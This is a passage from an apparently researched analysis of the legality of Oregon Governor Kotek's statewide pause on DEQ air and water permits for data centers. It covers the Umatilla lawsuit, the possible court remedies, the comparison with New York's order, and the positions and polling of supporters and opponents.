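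Kotek's lawyers could argue that DEQ is free of those steps. That is probably right, but it doesn't give DEQ the power to impose a moratorium. The law restricts a power that local governments already have through their control over land use. State agencies generally have only the powers the Legislature has given them, and the laws on DEQ's work deal with pollution. Kotek's staff may have meant this when they wrote that the state lacked authority, but they didn't explain.

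A local government that makes a practice of delaying or stopping the permits needed for construction must adopt either a formal moratorium or a public facilities strategy, according to FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 197 § 197.524*. A city therefore can't avoid the procedure by pausing permits without changing the law.

That requirement doesn't apply to DEQ, since it too is limited to local governments. But it shows that the Legislature recognized that officials can halt development by withholding permits, and required a formal process for that reason. Under state law, a letter from Hillsboro's mayor would not have been enough for the city to stop issuing construction permits for data centers. No equivalent law requires DEQ to hold a hearing or write findings to justify Kotek's pause, which covers the whole state and is due to last almost nine months.

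## May the agency lawfully stop deciding applications?

A governor can direct an agency to do only what the agency may lawfully do. So even if Kotek had the power to instruct Feldon, the pause is lawful only if DEQ could have stopped deciding data center applications on its own authority.

The state has a reasonable defense on deadlines, because Oregon law sets very few for these permits. Its position on procedure looks weaker, because a policy of holding back every data center permit until a set date looks like a rule, and DEQ doesn't seem to have adopted it as one.

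### Air permits

Chapter 468A of the Oregon Revised Statutes, which covers air pollution, sets no general deadline for DEQ to decide air permit applications. It provides that permits "shall be issued as provided in ORS 468.065," which covers application forms, fees and permit conditions but also sets no deadline for a decision.

Opponents of the pause can argue that "shall" requires DEQ to issue a permit to anyone who qualifies. The state can argue that the word only sets the procedure DEQ must follow when it does issue one. Both readings are plausible, but neither establishes how long DEQ may take to decide.

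The grounds for refusing a permit help the opponents more. Under the Oregon Legislature's chapter on DEQ's general powers, the agency may refuse a permit if it finds a false statement in the application, a breach of permit conditions, or a violation of pollution laws or of the Environmental Quality Commission's rules, standards or orders. These grounds all concern a particular applicant or project, and none of them covers a wish to reconsider the state's policy on an industry.

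Waiting leaves a company worse off than a refusal would in one respect, though the state could argue that DEQ hasn't refused anyone a permit. Under Oregon Administrative Rules' *Issuance or Denial of a Permit*, DEQ must give its reasons for denying an air permit, and the applicant has 20 days to request a formal hearing, but a company that is still waiting has no denial to appeal.

The same rule commits DEQ to acting "as expeditiously as possible" after public comment and any hearing. Under another rule, Oregon Administrative Rules' *Application Requirements*, DEQ has 15 days for a first check that an application contains enough information, and companies are to apply at least 60 days before they need a new permit. Neither rule sets a deadline for the final decision.

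The way DEQ applies the pause makes its duty to act promptly harder to enforce. That duty starts after public comment, and staff now stop work before that stage, so for most drafts it never takes effect.

Amazon's application in Boardman may be an exception, because DEQ opened public comment on it in September. If comment has closed and DEQ won't hold a hearing, waiting until July probably would not be acting "as expeditiously as possible." If DEQ grants the hearing that residents asked for, the duty to act that quickly will start only after the hearing.

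The Legislature has set firm deadlines for some permits. For example, DEQ's director must act within 30 days on air and water permit applications for drilling a geothermal well. A court could infer that the Legislature deliberately gave DEQ more time on other permits.

A 60-day deadline in chapter 468A is of limited use to developers. The state can require a company to submit its plans before building a new source of air pollution. If the state then issues no order within 60 days, construction may proceed unless federal law prohibits it. But the company must still comply with every other law, including the ban on building without an air permit. A developer who installed diesel generators after 60 days without a permit would still be breaking the law if the generators needed one.

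State law also seems to imply that DEQ can decide which applications to work on first. Companies can pay the agency to hire extra staff and speed up their applications, but DEQ may not change its "processing priorities or schedules" in the hope of getting such payments. That restriction would make little sense if DEQ could not choose the order of its work.

Applicants often wait more than 18 months already, so a judge might not find another nine months unreasonable. The reason for the delay could matter more than its length. An agency that is short of staff may be unable to decide faster, but DEQ can't use that excuse when it holds back a finished draft for policy reasons.

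### Wastewater permits

DEQ has clearer duties on water permits. Its rules commit it to reviewing each complete application "on its own merits," whether the water would go to a river or to land. Stopping applications because they come from data centers is hard to reconcile with that wording. DEQ could reply that its staff still review each application and are only postponing the decision.

The two main types of water permit have different deadlines once public comment ends. In the Oregon Administrative Rules, *Issuance of NPDES Permits* sets the deadline for permits for rivers, and *Issuance of WPCF Permits* sets the deadline for permits for land.

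| Permit | When DEQ must decide after public comment |
|---|---|
| Air (state permit) | "As expeditiously as possible" |
| Discharge to rivers and streams (NPDES) | "As soon as practicable" |
| Discharge to land (WPCF) | Within 45 days |

The pause could most clearly break the 45-day limit, which starts when public comment closes. If comment on a land-discharge permit had closed on October 9, DEQ would have had to decide by November 23. No report identifies an application at this stage. The limit also doesn't help a company whose draft permit DEQ hasn't published, because the 45 days haven't started.

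Kotek's instruction to stop processing cities' own applications may be harder to defend. If DEQ took the instruction literally, it isn't reviewing those applications on their merits.

The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Renewal of NPDES or WPCF Permits* lets a city keep its old permit until DEQ takes final action on the renewal, but only if the city has filed a completed renewal application. Under *OAR 340-045-0030*, the application still counts as on time if DEQ later asks for more information.

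This protection could hurt a city in court, because the state can point out that the city may keep treating its existing sewage.

### Federal deadlines and the wind ruling

The federal Clean Air Act sets deadlines for permit decisions on major sources of pollution. Regulators generally have 18 months to decide on a Title V operating permit and a year to decide on a construction permit for a new major source in an area that meets air quality standards.

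These deadlines probably don't apply to Oregon's data centers, since none of them are major sources, according to Oregon DEQ. Even if the 18-month deadline did apply, DEQ could hold a recent application for nine months and still decide it on time.

In August 2026, a federal judge in Oregon halted the US Defense Department's freeze on wind projects, which renewable energy groups and environmental nonprofits had challenged in court. The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the department had violated its deadlines for reviewing the projects' effects on military readiness, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*.

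The ruling is encouraging for opponents of the pause but may not help them much, because it concerned a federal agency and federal deadlines. The claims against Kotek's pause depend mainly on Oregon law, which sets no fixed deadline for most of the permits involved. The 45-day limit for land-discharge permits is the closest comparison to the federal deadlines.

### Is the pause a rule?

Opponents' second argument, which doesn't depend on deadlines, is that the pause is a rule that never went through the required public procedure. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Chapter 183* (2025), which contains the state's Administrative Procedures Act, defines a rule as an agency "directive, standard, regulation or statement of general applicability" that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy, or that describes the agency's procedures.

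The pause fits this definition well because it covers data centers across the state and sets a policy on when they can get permits. In *PNW Metal Recycling v. DEQ* (2023), the Oregon Supreme Court called rules "a species of lawmaking" and contrasted them with orders, through which an agency uses its executive powers or decides individual cases.

The pause also arguably suspends existing DEQ rules that commit the agency to reviewing applications and then deciding them. Amending or repealing a rule counts as rulemaking, and an agency that wants to suspend a rule without the usual notice must follow the procedure for temporary rules.

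Besides replying that the pause changes only the timing of DEQ's work, the state could rely on several exceptions and court decisions.

**Executive orders.** The definition of a rule excludes "executive orders of the Governor." The state could argue that this exception covers Kotek's letter because it is an order from the governor. But governors must file a certified copy of each executive order with the secretary of state, who publishes it in a bulletin, and news reports don't describe such a filing for the letter. The exception may also cover only the governor's own document, not DEQ's resulting policy. If it covered both, a governor could free any agency from public rulemaking just by giving it instructions.

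**Internal instructions.** The definition also leaves out instructions within or between agencies if they don't "substantially affect the interests of the public." The Oregon Court of Appeals explained this exception in 1983 in *Rogue Flyfishers, Inc. v. Water Policy Review Board*, a case about how a water board's staff should estimate stream flow. According to the official case notes to *Chapter 183* of the Oregon Revised Statutes, the court held that an internal directive affects people only as members of the agency and doesn't take effect by itself.

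The pause seems to fail the first part of that test, because it affects companies and cities outside DEQ. The state has a better argument on the second part, because the letter stops a permit only when DEQ's staff follow the letter, though they don't seem to have much choice.

In *PNW Metal Recycling*, DEQ had changed its view of when car dismantlers need a waste permit. The court held that the change was not a rule by itself, because DEQ had told only the companies that sued and had not announced a general policy. The state could point out that DEQ doesn't seem to have published a general policy on data centers either. But Kotek's letter was general from the start, and DEQ's spokesperson described a single practice for handling the applications.

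Calling the pause a series of individual decisions would also create a problem for the state. By law, DEQ decides individual air and water permits case by case, after weighing information about each applicant. If DEQ is deciding separately to hold each application, it should be able to give a reason that relates to that application.

In 1992 the Court of Appeals held that a directive setting out which prisoners had priority in using a law library was not a rule, because failing to follow it couldn't lead to discipline. The state might compare the pause to that directive, but the comparison is weak because a company that ignored the pause and built without a permit could face penalties.

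The closest precedent for the opponents is *Burke v. Children's Services Division*. A state agency had decided to end a program of child care payments. In 1976 the Court of Appeals held that the decision was a rule, not an internal directive, so the agency had to give notice and hold a hearing. In 1980 the Oregon Supreme Court held that the termination was ineffective because the agency had adopted only two temporary rules and never a permanent one.

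*Burke* shows that Oregon courts can treat a decision to stop doing something as a rule, even when the agency sees it as internal management. The match is imperfect because the agency in that case ended its payments, while DEQ is only delaying permits. The 2025 ruling against the transportation department also shows that the courts will judge a document by its effect rather than its form. The opponents' argument that the pause is a rule therefore seems to be the stronger one.

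### What a proper rule would have required

The Environmental Quality Commission may have had the power to stop new generators itself. A section of chapter 468A on regional air authorities also lets the commission "regulate, limit, control or prohibit by rule" any non-exempt source of air pollution within its jurisdiction. This could support a pause on air permits, although Kotek's office had said earlier that the state lacked authority for a moratorium.

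Relying on this power now would be awkward for the state because the commission has to use it "by rule." The commission would probably also need reasons related to air pollution, whereas Kotek's reason for the pause was to allow time to make policy.

An ordinary rulemaking would have finished before July. The commission must hold a public hearing and give certain legislators 49 days' notice, the longest notice period required. If it had given notice on October 9, a rule could have taken effect as early as November 27. An interested person could have asked for a postponement of 21 to 90 days, which would have moved that date to February 25, 2027, at the latest. Drafting the rule and estimating its cost to businesses and local governments would have taken extra time.

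The commission could have acted at once with a temporary rule, which needs no advance notice or hearing. But a temporary rule can last at most 180 days, so one that took effect on October 9 would have ended on April 7, 2027. Kotek's pause lasts 265 days, 85 days longer than a temporary rule could.

The commission could have started the pause with a temporary rule and continued it with an ordinary one. The law expressly allows an agency to adopt an identical rule through the ordinary process after a temporary one. Relying on a second temporary rule would have been riskier after *Burke*, although that case involved a permanent change and the pause has an end date.

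To adopt a temporary rule, the agency must also find that failing to act promptly would cause "serious prejudice" to the public interest or to the people concerned, and must explain why. In a 2020 case about the state's energy siting council, the Oregon Supreme Court ruled that judges should examine the substance of such a finding, and that legal uncertainty alone isn't enough to support one.

Kotek's wish for more time might not meet that standard, since uncertainty about future policy isn't obviously more urgent than uncertainty about the law. A finding about diesel pollution or nitrate in groundwater would have been more persuasive, but the commission would still have had to explain why DEQ couldn't address them by applying its existing standards to each permit.

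The commission could still adopt a temporary rule, which could last until July 1 if it took effect on or after January 2, 2027. But the rule might not justify the delay since October, and the commission would have to explain why the matter had become urgent after almost three months without one.

If a court decides that the pause is a rule, the missing procedure could be enough to invalidate it. Courts forgive small mistakes when an agency has substantially complied with the requirements, but DEQ doesn't seem to have attempted the process at all. A rule also has no legal effect until the agency files it with the secretary of state.

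### How New York's order compares

New York's order has a firmer basis than Oregon's letter, partly because Governor Hochul issued it as a formal executive order. If Kotek had done the same, the state could have relied more easily on the exception for executive orders in Oregon's definition of a rule. It would still have needed to show that she had the power to issue the order, which it failed to do for her union labor order.

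Hochul's order also applies only to certain discretionary approvals. An agency with discretion to approve or reject a project probably has more freedom to delay its decision. Reports of Kotek's letter don't mention a similar limit. The letter seems to cover even general water permits, whose conditions are standard.

New York's pause lasts until regulators finish an environmental study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The study gives the state an environmental reason to wait. Oregon's Advisory Committee covered some of the same subjects, but its job was to recommend policy, and Oregon's pause lasts longer than the committee's work.

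The New York order is also narrower. Besides its 50-megawatt threshold, it exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These limits make it easier to argue that the state is targeting the projects with the largest effects.

Oregon's pause has one clear advantage over New York's, its end date. New York set no deadline for its study, so its pause could last for years. That state must hold a technical conference on connecting data centers to the grid by the end of 2026 and publish proposals by February 12, 2027, but neither step ends the pause.

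Hochul's order may also be unlawful. Davis Wright Tremaine listed several unsettled questions about it, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing and whether the order creates new requirements without formal rulemaking. The firm also asked whether developers who have already invested heavily might have a legal right to continue, and whether similar projects could get different treatment depending on how far their applications had progressed. Both issues could come up in Oregon, where a company that got its permit in early October can build and a competitor whose draft was a week behind may have to wait until July.

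## What does the Umatilla lawsuit argue, and what could a court order?

On November 11, 2026, the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked an Oregon circuit court, a state trial court, to make DEQ start processing data center permits again. OPB reported the filing a week later but didn't say which county the plaintiffs filed in, which law they are relying on, or whether Kotek or Feldon is a party alongside the agency.

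As of December 5, 2026, the petition appeared to be the only lawsuit over the permit pause, with no apparent suits by Amazon, other data center companies, unions or other counties. There were also no apparent reports of an answer from the state, a hearing or a ruling. DEQ declined to comment on the petition.

In a separate Oregon case, the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon, a city councilor and others sued in June over tax breaks for data centers in Hillsboro, according to OPB's *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (2026). That lawsuit came more than three months before Kotek's letter and does not concern pollution permits.

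### The argument

The city and county argue that Kotek overstepped her authority. Their attorneys point out that she didn't amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules when she ordered the pause, so they believe the rules still apply and DEQ must keep considering applications on their merits. The petition calls the pause a "categorical suspension," presumably because it stops data center applications regardless of what each one contains.

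The state may well agree that the rules haven't changed, but it will probably argue that they let DEQ choose when to decide. The petitioners can answer this argument better for water permits than for air permits, because DEQ's water rules expressly commit it to reviewing each complete application on its own merits. That is a problem for Umatilla because the air permit is the one every large data center needs.

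A judge could rule for the petitioners without deciding how much power a governor has over DEQ. If the rules require a decision, DEQ has to make one, no matter who told it to stop. Kotek's authority matters more if the rules let DEQ decide when to act, because the petitioners could then argue that DEQ was following an order Kotek had no power to give rather than making its own choice to wait.

### The $1.2 billion

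According to the petition, the pause "threatens to drive away more than $1.2 billion in additional private investment" now under negotiation for the city and county. OPB doesn't report which projects this figure covers or how the petitioners calculated it.

The $1.2 billion is far larger than the losses the city cited when it declared an emergency in October, largely because it counts money that companies might spend, mostly on their own projects, rather than revenue for local governments. A single campus could account for all of it, since the developers in Salem planned to spend $5 billion on one data center.

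The figure may also overstate the effect of the pause. A company still negotiating may not have applied for a permit yet, and a new application might not reach the public comment stage before July anyway.

The petitioners could respond that uncertainty itself is harmful, because a company choosing between Umatilla and a site in another state might not want to wait for Oregon to decide. To prove this, they would probably need evidence from the companies, which could be hard to share. Both governments have signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon, according to public records that Oregon Rural Action obtained. The group said the agreements stay in effect for five years even after one side ends the deal.

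### Three ways to challenge the pause

Umatilla's request most closely fits ORS 183.490, a one-sentence provision in Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act. Under it, a court may compel an agency to act if the agency has "unlawfully refused" to act or make a decision, or has "unreasonably delayed" doing so.

Opponents of the pause could also consider mandamus or a rule challenge. Mandamus, covered in chapter 34 of Oregon's statutes, is a court order requiring an official to carry out a clear legal duty. In a rule challenge, the Court of Appeals decides whether an agency's rule is valid.

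| Procedure | Where it starts | What the court could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to act (ORS 183.490) | Circuit court | Order DEQ to make decisions | Showing that the delay is unlawful or unreasonable |
| Mandamus (ORS chapter 34) | Usually circuit court | Order DEQ to carry out a clear duty | Courts refuse it when another remedy is available |
| Rule challenge (ORS 183.400) | Court of Appeals | Declare the pause invalid | Showing that the pause is a rule |

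Mandamus looks the least promising. The case notes to ORS 183.490 list decisions from 1987 and 1991 in which the Court of Appeals held that people with a remedy under the Administrative Procedures Act can't get mandamus, even if they tried that remedy and lost.

A rule challenge could achieve the most, because a Court of Appeals ruling that the pause is invalid would end it statewide, while an order to act might cover only certain applications. Any person can bring a rule challenge, so the city and county wouldn't have to show that the pause had harmed them. A rule challenge also suits what seems to be the best argument against the pause, that DEQ adopted a rule without the required public procedure. Umatilla went to circuit court instead, though it could still file a rule challenge separately.

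Contractors have previously challenged the Oregon transportation department's union labor agreements in three cases, filed in more than one court, as the Oregon Supreme Court noted in *Oregon-Columbia Chapter AGC v. ODOT* (2025).

A recent dispute over oysters shows why the choice of procedure matters. Hayes Oyster Company wanted the Oregon Department of Agriculture to adopt rules to keep manure bacteria out of the Tillamook Bay watershed. DEQ had set a pollution limit of zero for farm buildings and manured pastures in 2001, and the company argued that the agriculture department had to put that limit into a rule. The agriculture department declined, saying its existing plan and rules were enough.

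In *Hayes Oyster Co. v. Dept. of Agriculture* (2024), the Oregon Court of Appeals revived one of the company's three claims after a trial court had dismissed them all. The company couldn't get ordinary review of the department's refusal, because the refusal wasn't a final order. It also couldn't seek a general declaration of its legal rights, because the Administrative Procedures Act provides the only ways to challenge an agency's rules or its failure to act. But it could sue under ORS 183.490, because it claimed that the department hadn't taken a specific action the law required. The court didn't decide whether the company was right about the law.

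Kotek's letter probably isn't a final order either. In the oyster case, the court said a final order can't leave the agency free to consider the matter further, and under the pause DEQ would still decide the applications later. ORS 183.490 therefore looks like the right procedure for Umatilla, since it is meant for cases with no final order to review.

The state could still use the oyster ruling to argue that Umatilla is in the wrong court because, if the pause is really a rule, only the Court of Appeals should review it. The petitioners claim that no rule has changed, so they can respond that they want DEQ to follow its existing rules and are not asking a circuit court to strike one down.

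Umatilla probably filed on time. People normally have 60 days to challenge an agency's final order in circuit court, and Umatilla filed 33 days after Kotek's letter. It could file either in Marion County, where the state capital is, or in its home county. Judge Hart, who ruled against Kotek's union labor order, sits in Marion County.

### Can a city and a county bring the case?

DEQ issues air permits to the companies that own the data centers, and no company seems to have joined the petition. The state may therefore argue that any duty DEQ has to make a decision is to the applicants, not to local governments that hope to benefit from their projects.

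ORS 183.490 requires the same kind of petition as a challenge to an agency's order. The Oregon Court of Appeals quoted the petition requirements in *Wyers v. Dressler* (1979). The petitioner had to explain its interest and show how the order had left it "adversely affected or aggrieved."

The pause also stops cities from changing their wastewater permits to serve data centers. If Umatilla has an application pending for such a change, DEQ is withholding a decision from the city itself, and the state would have trouble calling the city a bystander. OPB doesn't report whether Umatilla has one pending.

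Without one, the city and county have to rely on the money they expect to lose. Lost tax payments are a concrete harm and could be enough, but the city and county would need to connect the losses to DEQ's delay. A finished draft permit sitting at DEQ for a building in Umatilla is stronger evidence than an investment that might fall through for other reasons.

Oregon courts sometimes allow someone other than the applicant to challenge an agency's decision. According to the case notes to the Oregon Legislature's *Judicial review of agency orders*, people who intervene in a state proceeding over an energy facility can ask a court to review the decision if they meet the law's other requirements. The comparison with the Umatilla lawsuit is imperfect because those people had already taken part in the agency's process.

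Amazon would have an easier time showing it has the right to sue, because it is an applicant and its Boardman project had already reached public comment when Kotek wrote to DEQ. If the judge finds that local governments can't bring the case, a company in Amazon's position could file nearly the same petition.

### Is a pause a refusal?

The petitioners don't have to prove that DEQ refused to act, because ORS 183.490 also covers unreasonable delay. The state can argue that there has been no refusal, since the pause ends in July and staff are still preparing drafts.

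The law's wording became more favorable to the challengers in 1979, when the Legislature added refusing to "make a decision" and delay in "making a decision." It had previously mentioned only an agency's refusal to act or delay in acting. Under the old wording, DEQ might have argued that checking emissions and drafting permits counted as acting. That argument is harder to make now because the pause holds back the decision.

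The state could also argue that DEQ did make a decision, which was to wait, and that Umatilla disagrees with it. Courts don't use ORS 183.490 to correct an agency's mistakes. In the 1990s the Division of State Lands, which managed state land leased for grazing, extended expiring leases by a year or less while it worked on a new leasing policy. Leaseholders sued, saying the 1983 policy entitled them to 20-year terms.

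The Oregon Court of Appeals ruled in *Mendieta v. Division of State Lands* (1997) that the leaseholders couldn't use ORS 183.490 because the agency had acted by signing the leases, and they could have challenged those leases as final orders.

*Mendieta* is useful to the state because both agencies were waiting for a new policy. But the leaseholders in that case received short leases, which they could challenge in court. A data center company waiting for a DEQ permit has received neither a permit nor a denial. A judge would probably be reluctant to rule both that the pause is an "action", and so outside ORS 183.490, and that it isn't a final order, because applicants would then have no way to challenge the delay in circuit court.

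It is harder to predict whether a court would find the delay unreasonable, since the reason for it could matter more than its length. The petitioners' case would be much stronger if they could point to specific drafts that DEQ had finished and put aside.

### What a judge could order

Even if Umatilla wins, the judge probably can't order DEQ to approve any data centers. The clearest precedent is *Bay River, Inc. v. Environmental Quality Commission* (1976), a case against DEQ and its commission. A circuit court had ordered DEQ to issue sewage permits for a housing development that Bay River planned in Lincoln County. The state appealed, and the Oregon Court of Appeals held that when an agency delays unreasonably, a court can only order it to proceed "with greater alacrity."

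A year later the Oregon Court of Appeals (1977) explained that a court can make an agency use its discretion but can't tell the agency how to use it. A court can also make an agency meet its obligations under a statute "or those obligations imposed by agency rule." The power to enforce agency rules helps the petitioners, because state law sets few deadlines for these permits and their argument depends on DEQ's own rules.

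An order would therefore likely require DEQ to ignore the letter, publish finished drafts for comment, hold any hearings and then decide. DEQ could still ask for more information, add conditions or refuse an application that doesn't meet its standards. Residents who oppose a project would get the chance to comment that the pause has postponed.

General water permits might be an exception because their conditions are standard. If a company clearly qualified for one and DEQ had no real choice to make, a judge might be able to order DEQ to grant it. Such an order would matter little for a large data center, which would still need an air permit.

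The judge may also be able to use ORS 183.486, which lets a court reviewing an agency order set aside the agency's action, declare what the law requires and grant extra relief to undo the effects of action "wrongfully taken or withheld." That section refers to reviews of orders and doesn't mention ORS 183.490, so it is unclear how much of it would apply to Umatilla's case.

The judge would also have to decide which applications the order covers. According to OPB, the petition asks for DEQ to process data center applications generally. A cautious judge could limit the order to projects in Umatilla County, because those affect the petitioners. The pause would then continue in Hillsboro and in neighboring Morrow County.

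### Will the case outlast the pause?

When Umatilla filed, the pause had less than eight months left. A trial judge could easily rule in that time, but an appeal would probably take longer. Hayes Oyster, for example, first asked for its rules in 2019. The Court of Appeals heard its case in January 2023 and ruled in June 2024, but only sent one claim back to the trial court.

An early, temporary order would therefore help Umatilla more than a final victory. In the union labor case, Judge Hart blocked Kotek's order on March 24, 2025, the month after contractors sued. He announced the decision in the courtroom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the court moves as quickly in this case, Umatilla could have a ruling by early January. OPB doesn't report that the city and county have asked for a temporary order, but they still could.

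To get one, they would normally have to show that waiting for a final ruling would cause harm the court couldn't repair later. The $1.2 billion would matter most at this step, and the state would also have the most reason to question it here.

The state might have been better protected if the Environmental Quality Commission had ordered the pause. The Oregon Legislature's *Environmental Quality Generally* requires a court to consider the public interest in keeping a commission order in force before suspending it. That requirement may not apply to a letter from the governor. A judge could still consider the public interest, and would probably hear many arguments about diesel exhaust and groundwater.

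If Umatilla won an early order, the state could ask the Oregon Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, which can also be used against a trial judge. A group of construction unions tried this after a Marion County judge blocked the transportation department's labor agreement, but the Supreme Court dismissed its petition.

If the pause expires before the judge rules, the state will probably ask for the case to be dismissed as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. Oregon law has an exception for government actions that officials could repeat and that tend to end before courts can review them. A nine-month pause ordered by letter seems likely to qualify, particularly if Kotek hasn't ruled out another. The judge could then decide whether the pause was lawful, but could no longer order DEQ to end it.

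## Who opposed the pause, who supported it, and did the election change anything?

Amazon and local governments in eastern and central Oregon opposed the permit pause. Environmental campaigners welcomed it. Officials in Hillsboro, which had already adopted its own moratorium, also wanted to slow data center growth. Polls from before the letter suggest that most Oregon voters favor a temporary halt.

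Kotek won reelection on November 3, so she will still be governor when the pause is due to end. But the result is weak evidence that voters wanted the pause, because both major candidates had backed a moratorium.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon told OPB it was disappointed, and an executive warned that Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment because of the pause. Shannon Kellogg, a public policy vice president at Amazon's cloud business, said Kotek had acted "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with the workers, businesses and cities affected.

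The complaint about consultation seems fair. The Advisory Committee had held public meetings for months, but they were about long-term policy. No one outside the government seems to have had a chance to comment on a permit freeze.

The claim about jobs is harder to check because OPB's report doesn't list any projects or describe a method. The estimate that data centers support 10,400 jobs in Oregon covers existing operations, which the pause doesn't close.

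Construction jobs are more exposed to the pause. The research firm ECOnorthwest estimated that building data centers had directly created about 3,900 jobs and $980 million in labor income, according to McNamara. Crews can often move from one phase of a campus to the next, and a pause on expansions could interrupt that work. Amazon's figure of "thousands of jobs" is plausible if it includes construction, though the pause might only delay many of those jobs.

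No building trades union seems to have commented publicly on the permit pause, even though union members could lose work. The unions' silence doesn't mean they support it.

Amazon has built relationships with local officials in Oregon for most of the past 15 years, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). In 2023, when Kelly Doherty had been on the Port of Morrow's commission for less than a month, an Amazon representative congratulated her on winning the seat and offered to introduce her to two executives, Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee. In early October 2026, days before Kotek's letter, Amazon pledged $1 billion as it tried to win over a skeptical public.

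Sharma and Lee also presented Amazon's case to state legislators on September 8. Lee cited the company's investment in wind and solar power and its payments for electrical upgrades, which she said protected other customers from higher rates. According to Sierra, she also said that an Amazon data center uses less water than the local agriculture industry. That comparison is not very informative because it sets one data center against a whole industry in a farming region.

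### Local governments in the east

Some officials in eastern Oregon objected mainly to losing control. When Kotek paused dealings in state land in September, David Sykes, chair of Morrow County's commissioners, told Sierra that the state could do what it wanted with its own property, but that decisions about private land "should be left to the counties." The permit pause that followed a month later also covered private land.

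Sykes declined to say whether he wanted more data centers. An official can consistently oppose Kotek's pause and still be lukewarm about the industry.

Other officials were worried about money, and the City of Umatilla reacted most strongly. On October 20 its council declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." The declaration couldn't lift the pause, but according to OPB, councilors hoped it would help them persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other towns with data centers or prepare for legal action. Three weeks later, the city and Umatilla County went to court.

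Umatilla officials estimated that the pause would cost the city $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure, along with other contributions from data center companies. The city also warned that the pause could delay money for homeowners' tax relief, as Megaw (2026) reported in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief*. City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that Umatilla shouldn't have to "wait until investments are abandoned, jobs are lost, or essential services are compromised."

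These losses are mostly money the city expected to receive in the future, and the city manager has said the city isn't considering bankruptcy, according to *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The cost to Umatilla depends heavily on whether companies wait out the pause or build in another state. If every project started about nine months late, the city would lose a little under $2 million of the annual payments and get the water works later. If the companies built elsewhere, the city could lose $2.5 million every year and might have to pay for the water works itself. There is little public evidence about which is more likely.

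Udinmwen also writes that $5 billion in private funding is at risk, more than four times the $1.2 billion in the November petition. The two figures may cover different projects.

At the council meeting, two residents raised concerns about data centers and a third supported the declaration. One resident, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town relied too much on the industry's money. City staff answered that data centers bring in revenue and are not an expense. Only a few people attended, so the meeting is poor evidence of local opinion.

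### Campaigners and cities that wanted a halt

Oregon Rural Action, the nonprofit that made Kotek's letter public, supported the pause, but its policy director, Kaleb Lay, told OPB that it wasn't enough and that Oregon needed new laws on data centers' water use, electricity use and secrecy.

The group and its allies want a three-year moratorium, which would last about four times as long as Kotek's pause. Four Democratic legislators had announced in August that they would propose one for new, large data centers. Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* that with this proposal, Oregon joined 15 other states where pauses had been proposed in the past year. Kotek's pause is broader in some ways because it isn't limited to new or large sites.

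Support for regulation crosses party lines, even in eastern Oregon. Jim Doherty, the Republican former Morrow County commissioner who doubted Amazon's figures on generator use, spoke at the September rally where Kotek endorsed a statewide moratorium. "The honeymoon is over," he told Sierra. He dismissed Amazon's local donations because the company also receives large tax breaks, and he thought the issue could unite rural and urban Oregon. Doherty had recently lost a primary for a state House seat, so he may not be typical of the area's Republican voters.

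Hillsboro, the center of Oregon's tech industry, adopted its 120-day moratorium on July 27 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses*). It would have expired around November 24 unless the council extended it, and no news outlet seems to have reported an extension. In October, OPB reported that Hillsboro officials had embraced the push to slow and regulate data centers.

Politicians there had an electoral reason to do so. Earlier in the year, the area's state senator, Janeen Sollman, had lost the Democratic primary to Myrna Muñoz, a newcomer whose campaign drew heavily on anger about data centers (Nanguneri, 2026, *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan*).

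Woodburn, a city south of Portland, adopted a moratorium in September. Officials there worried that the city might not have enough water for a data center, according to OPB's *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

Hillsboro and Woodburn chose to halt data centers themselves, while Kotek's pause imposed a halt on Umatilla. Local control is therefore an argument for a moratorium in some cities and against Kotek's pause in others.

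### Amazon's nondisclosure agreements

Six days after Umatilla filed its petition, Oregon Rural Action published the results of its public records requests. The group had found nondisclosure agreements between Amazon and nine local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties, including both petitioners, according to OPB. The agreements forbid officials from sharing certain information and renew automatically every three years.

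According to one record, an Amazon representative declined in 2017 to give Hermiston's city manager data on the company's wastewater unless the city signed an agreement. Hermiston now has data centers on its sewer system.

Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident quoted in Oregon Rural Action's press release, said the records proved that "the data center boom here is built on a foundation of secrecy." The group also pointed out that some of the governments defending Amazon had signed agreements with the company.

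The agreements make Umatilla's estimates harder for outsiders to check, because some of the relevant facts may be confidential. They also weaken the argument that local governments should decide these matters for themselves, since residents can't easily judge a deal without knowing how much water it involves. The agreements don't, however, show that the estimates are wrong or that Umatilla's officials acted improperly.

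Amazon didn't respond to OPB before publication, and neither petitioner seems to have replied publicly. OPB noted that Amazon had committed to stop using nondisclosure agreements. The old agreements last for years after termination, so they may still bind local governments unless Amazon releases those governments from them.

### What the polls found

Nearly two-thirds of likely Oregon voters favored a temporary ban on data centers in a poll that OPB commissioned from DHM Research, a nonpartisan firm in Portland. More than 70% opposed building a data center near their home. OPB published the results on October 13, the day Kotek's letter became public.

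The figures probably come from DHM's September survey of 915 likely voters for OPB, which had a margin of error of 3.24 percentage points (OPB, 2026). If so, even the low end of the range is a clear majority.

DHM had found almost the same level of support in July. In a survey of 600 voters, 67% supported a temporary halt to construction and 77% opposed tax breaks for the companies, according to Axios' *Poll finds Oregon wary of AI and data centers* (2026). DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), also from July, found 66% support for a proposal to "place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction."

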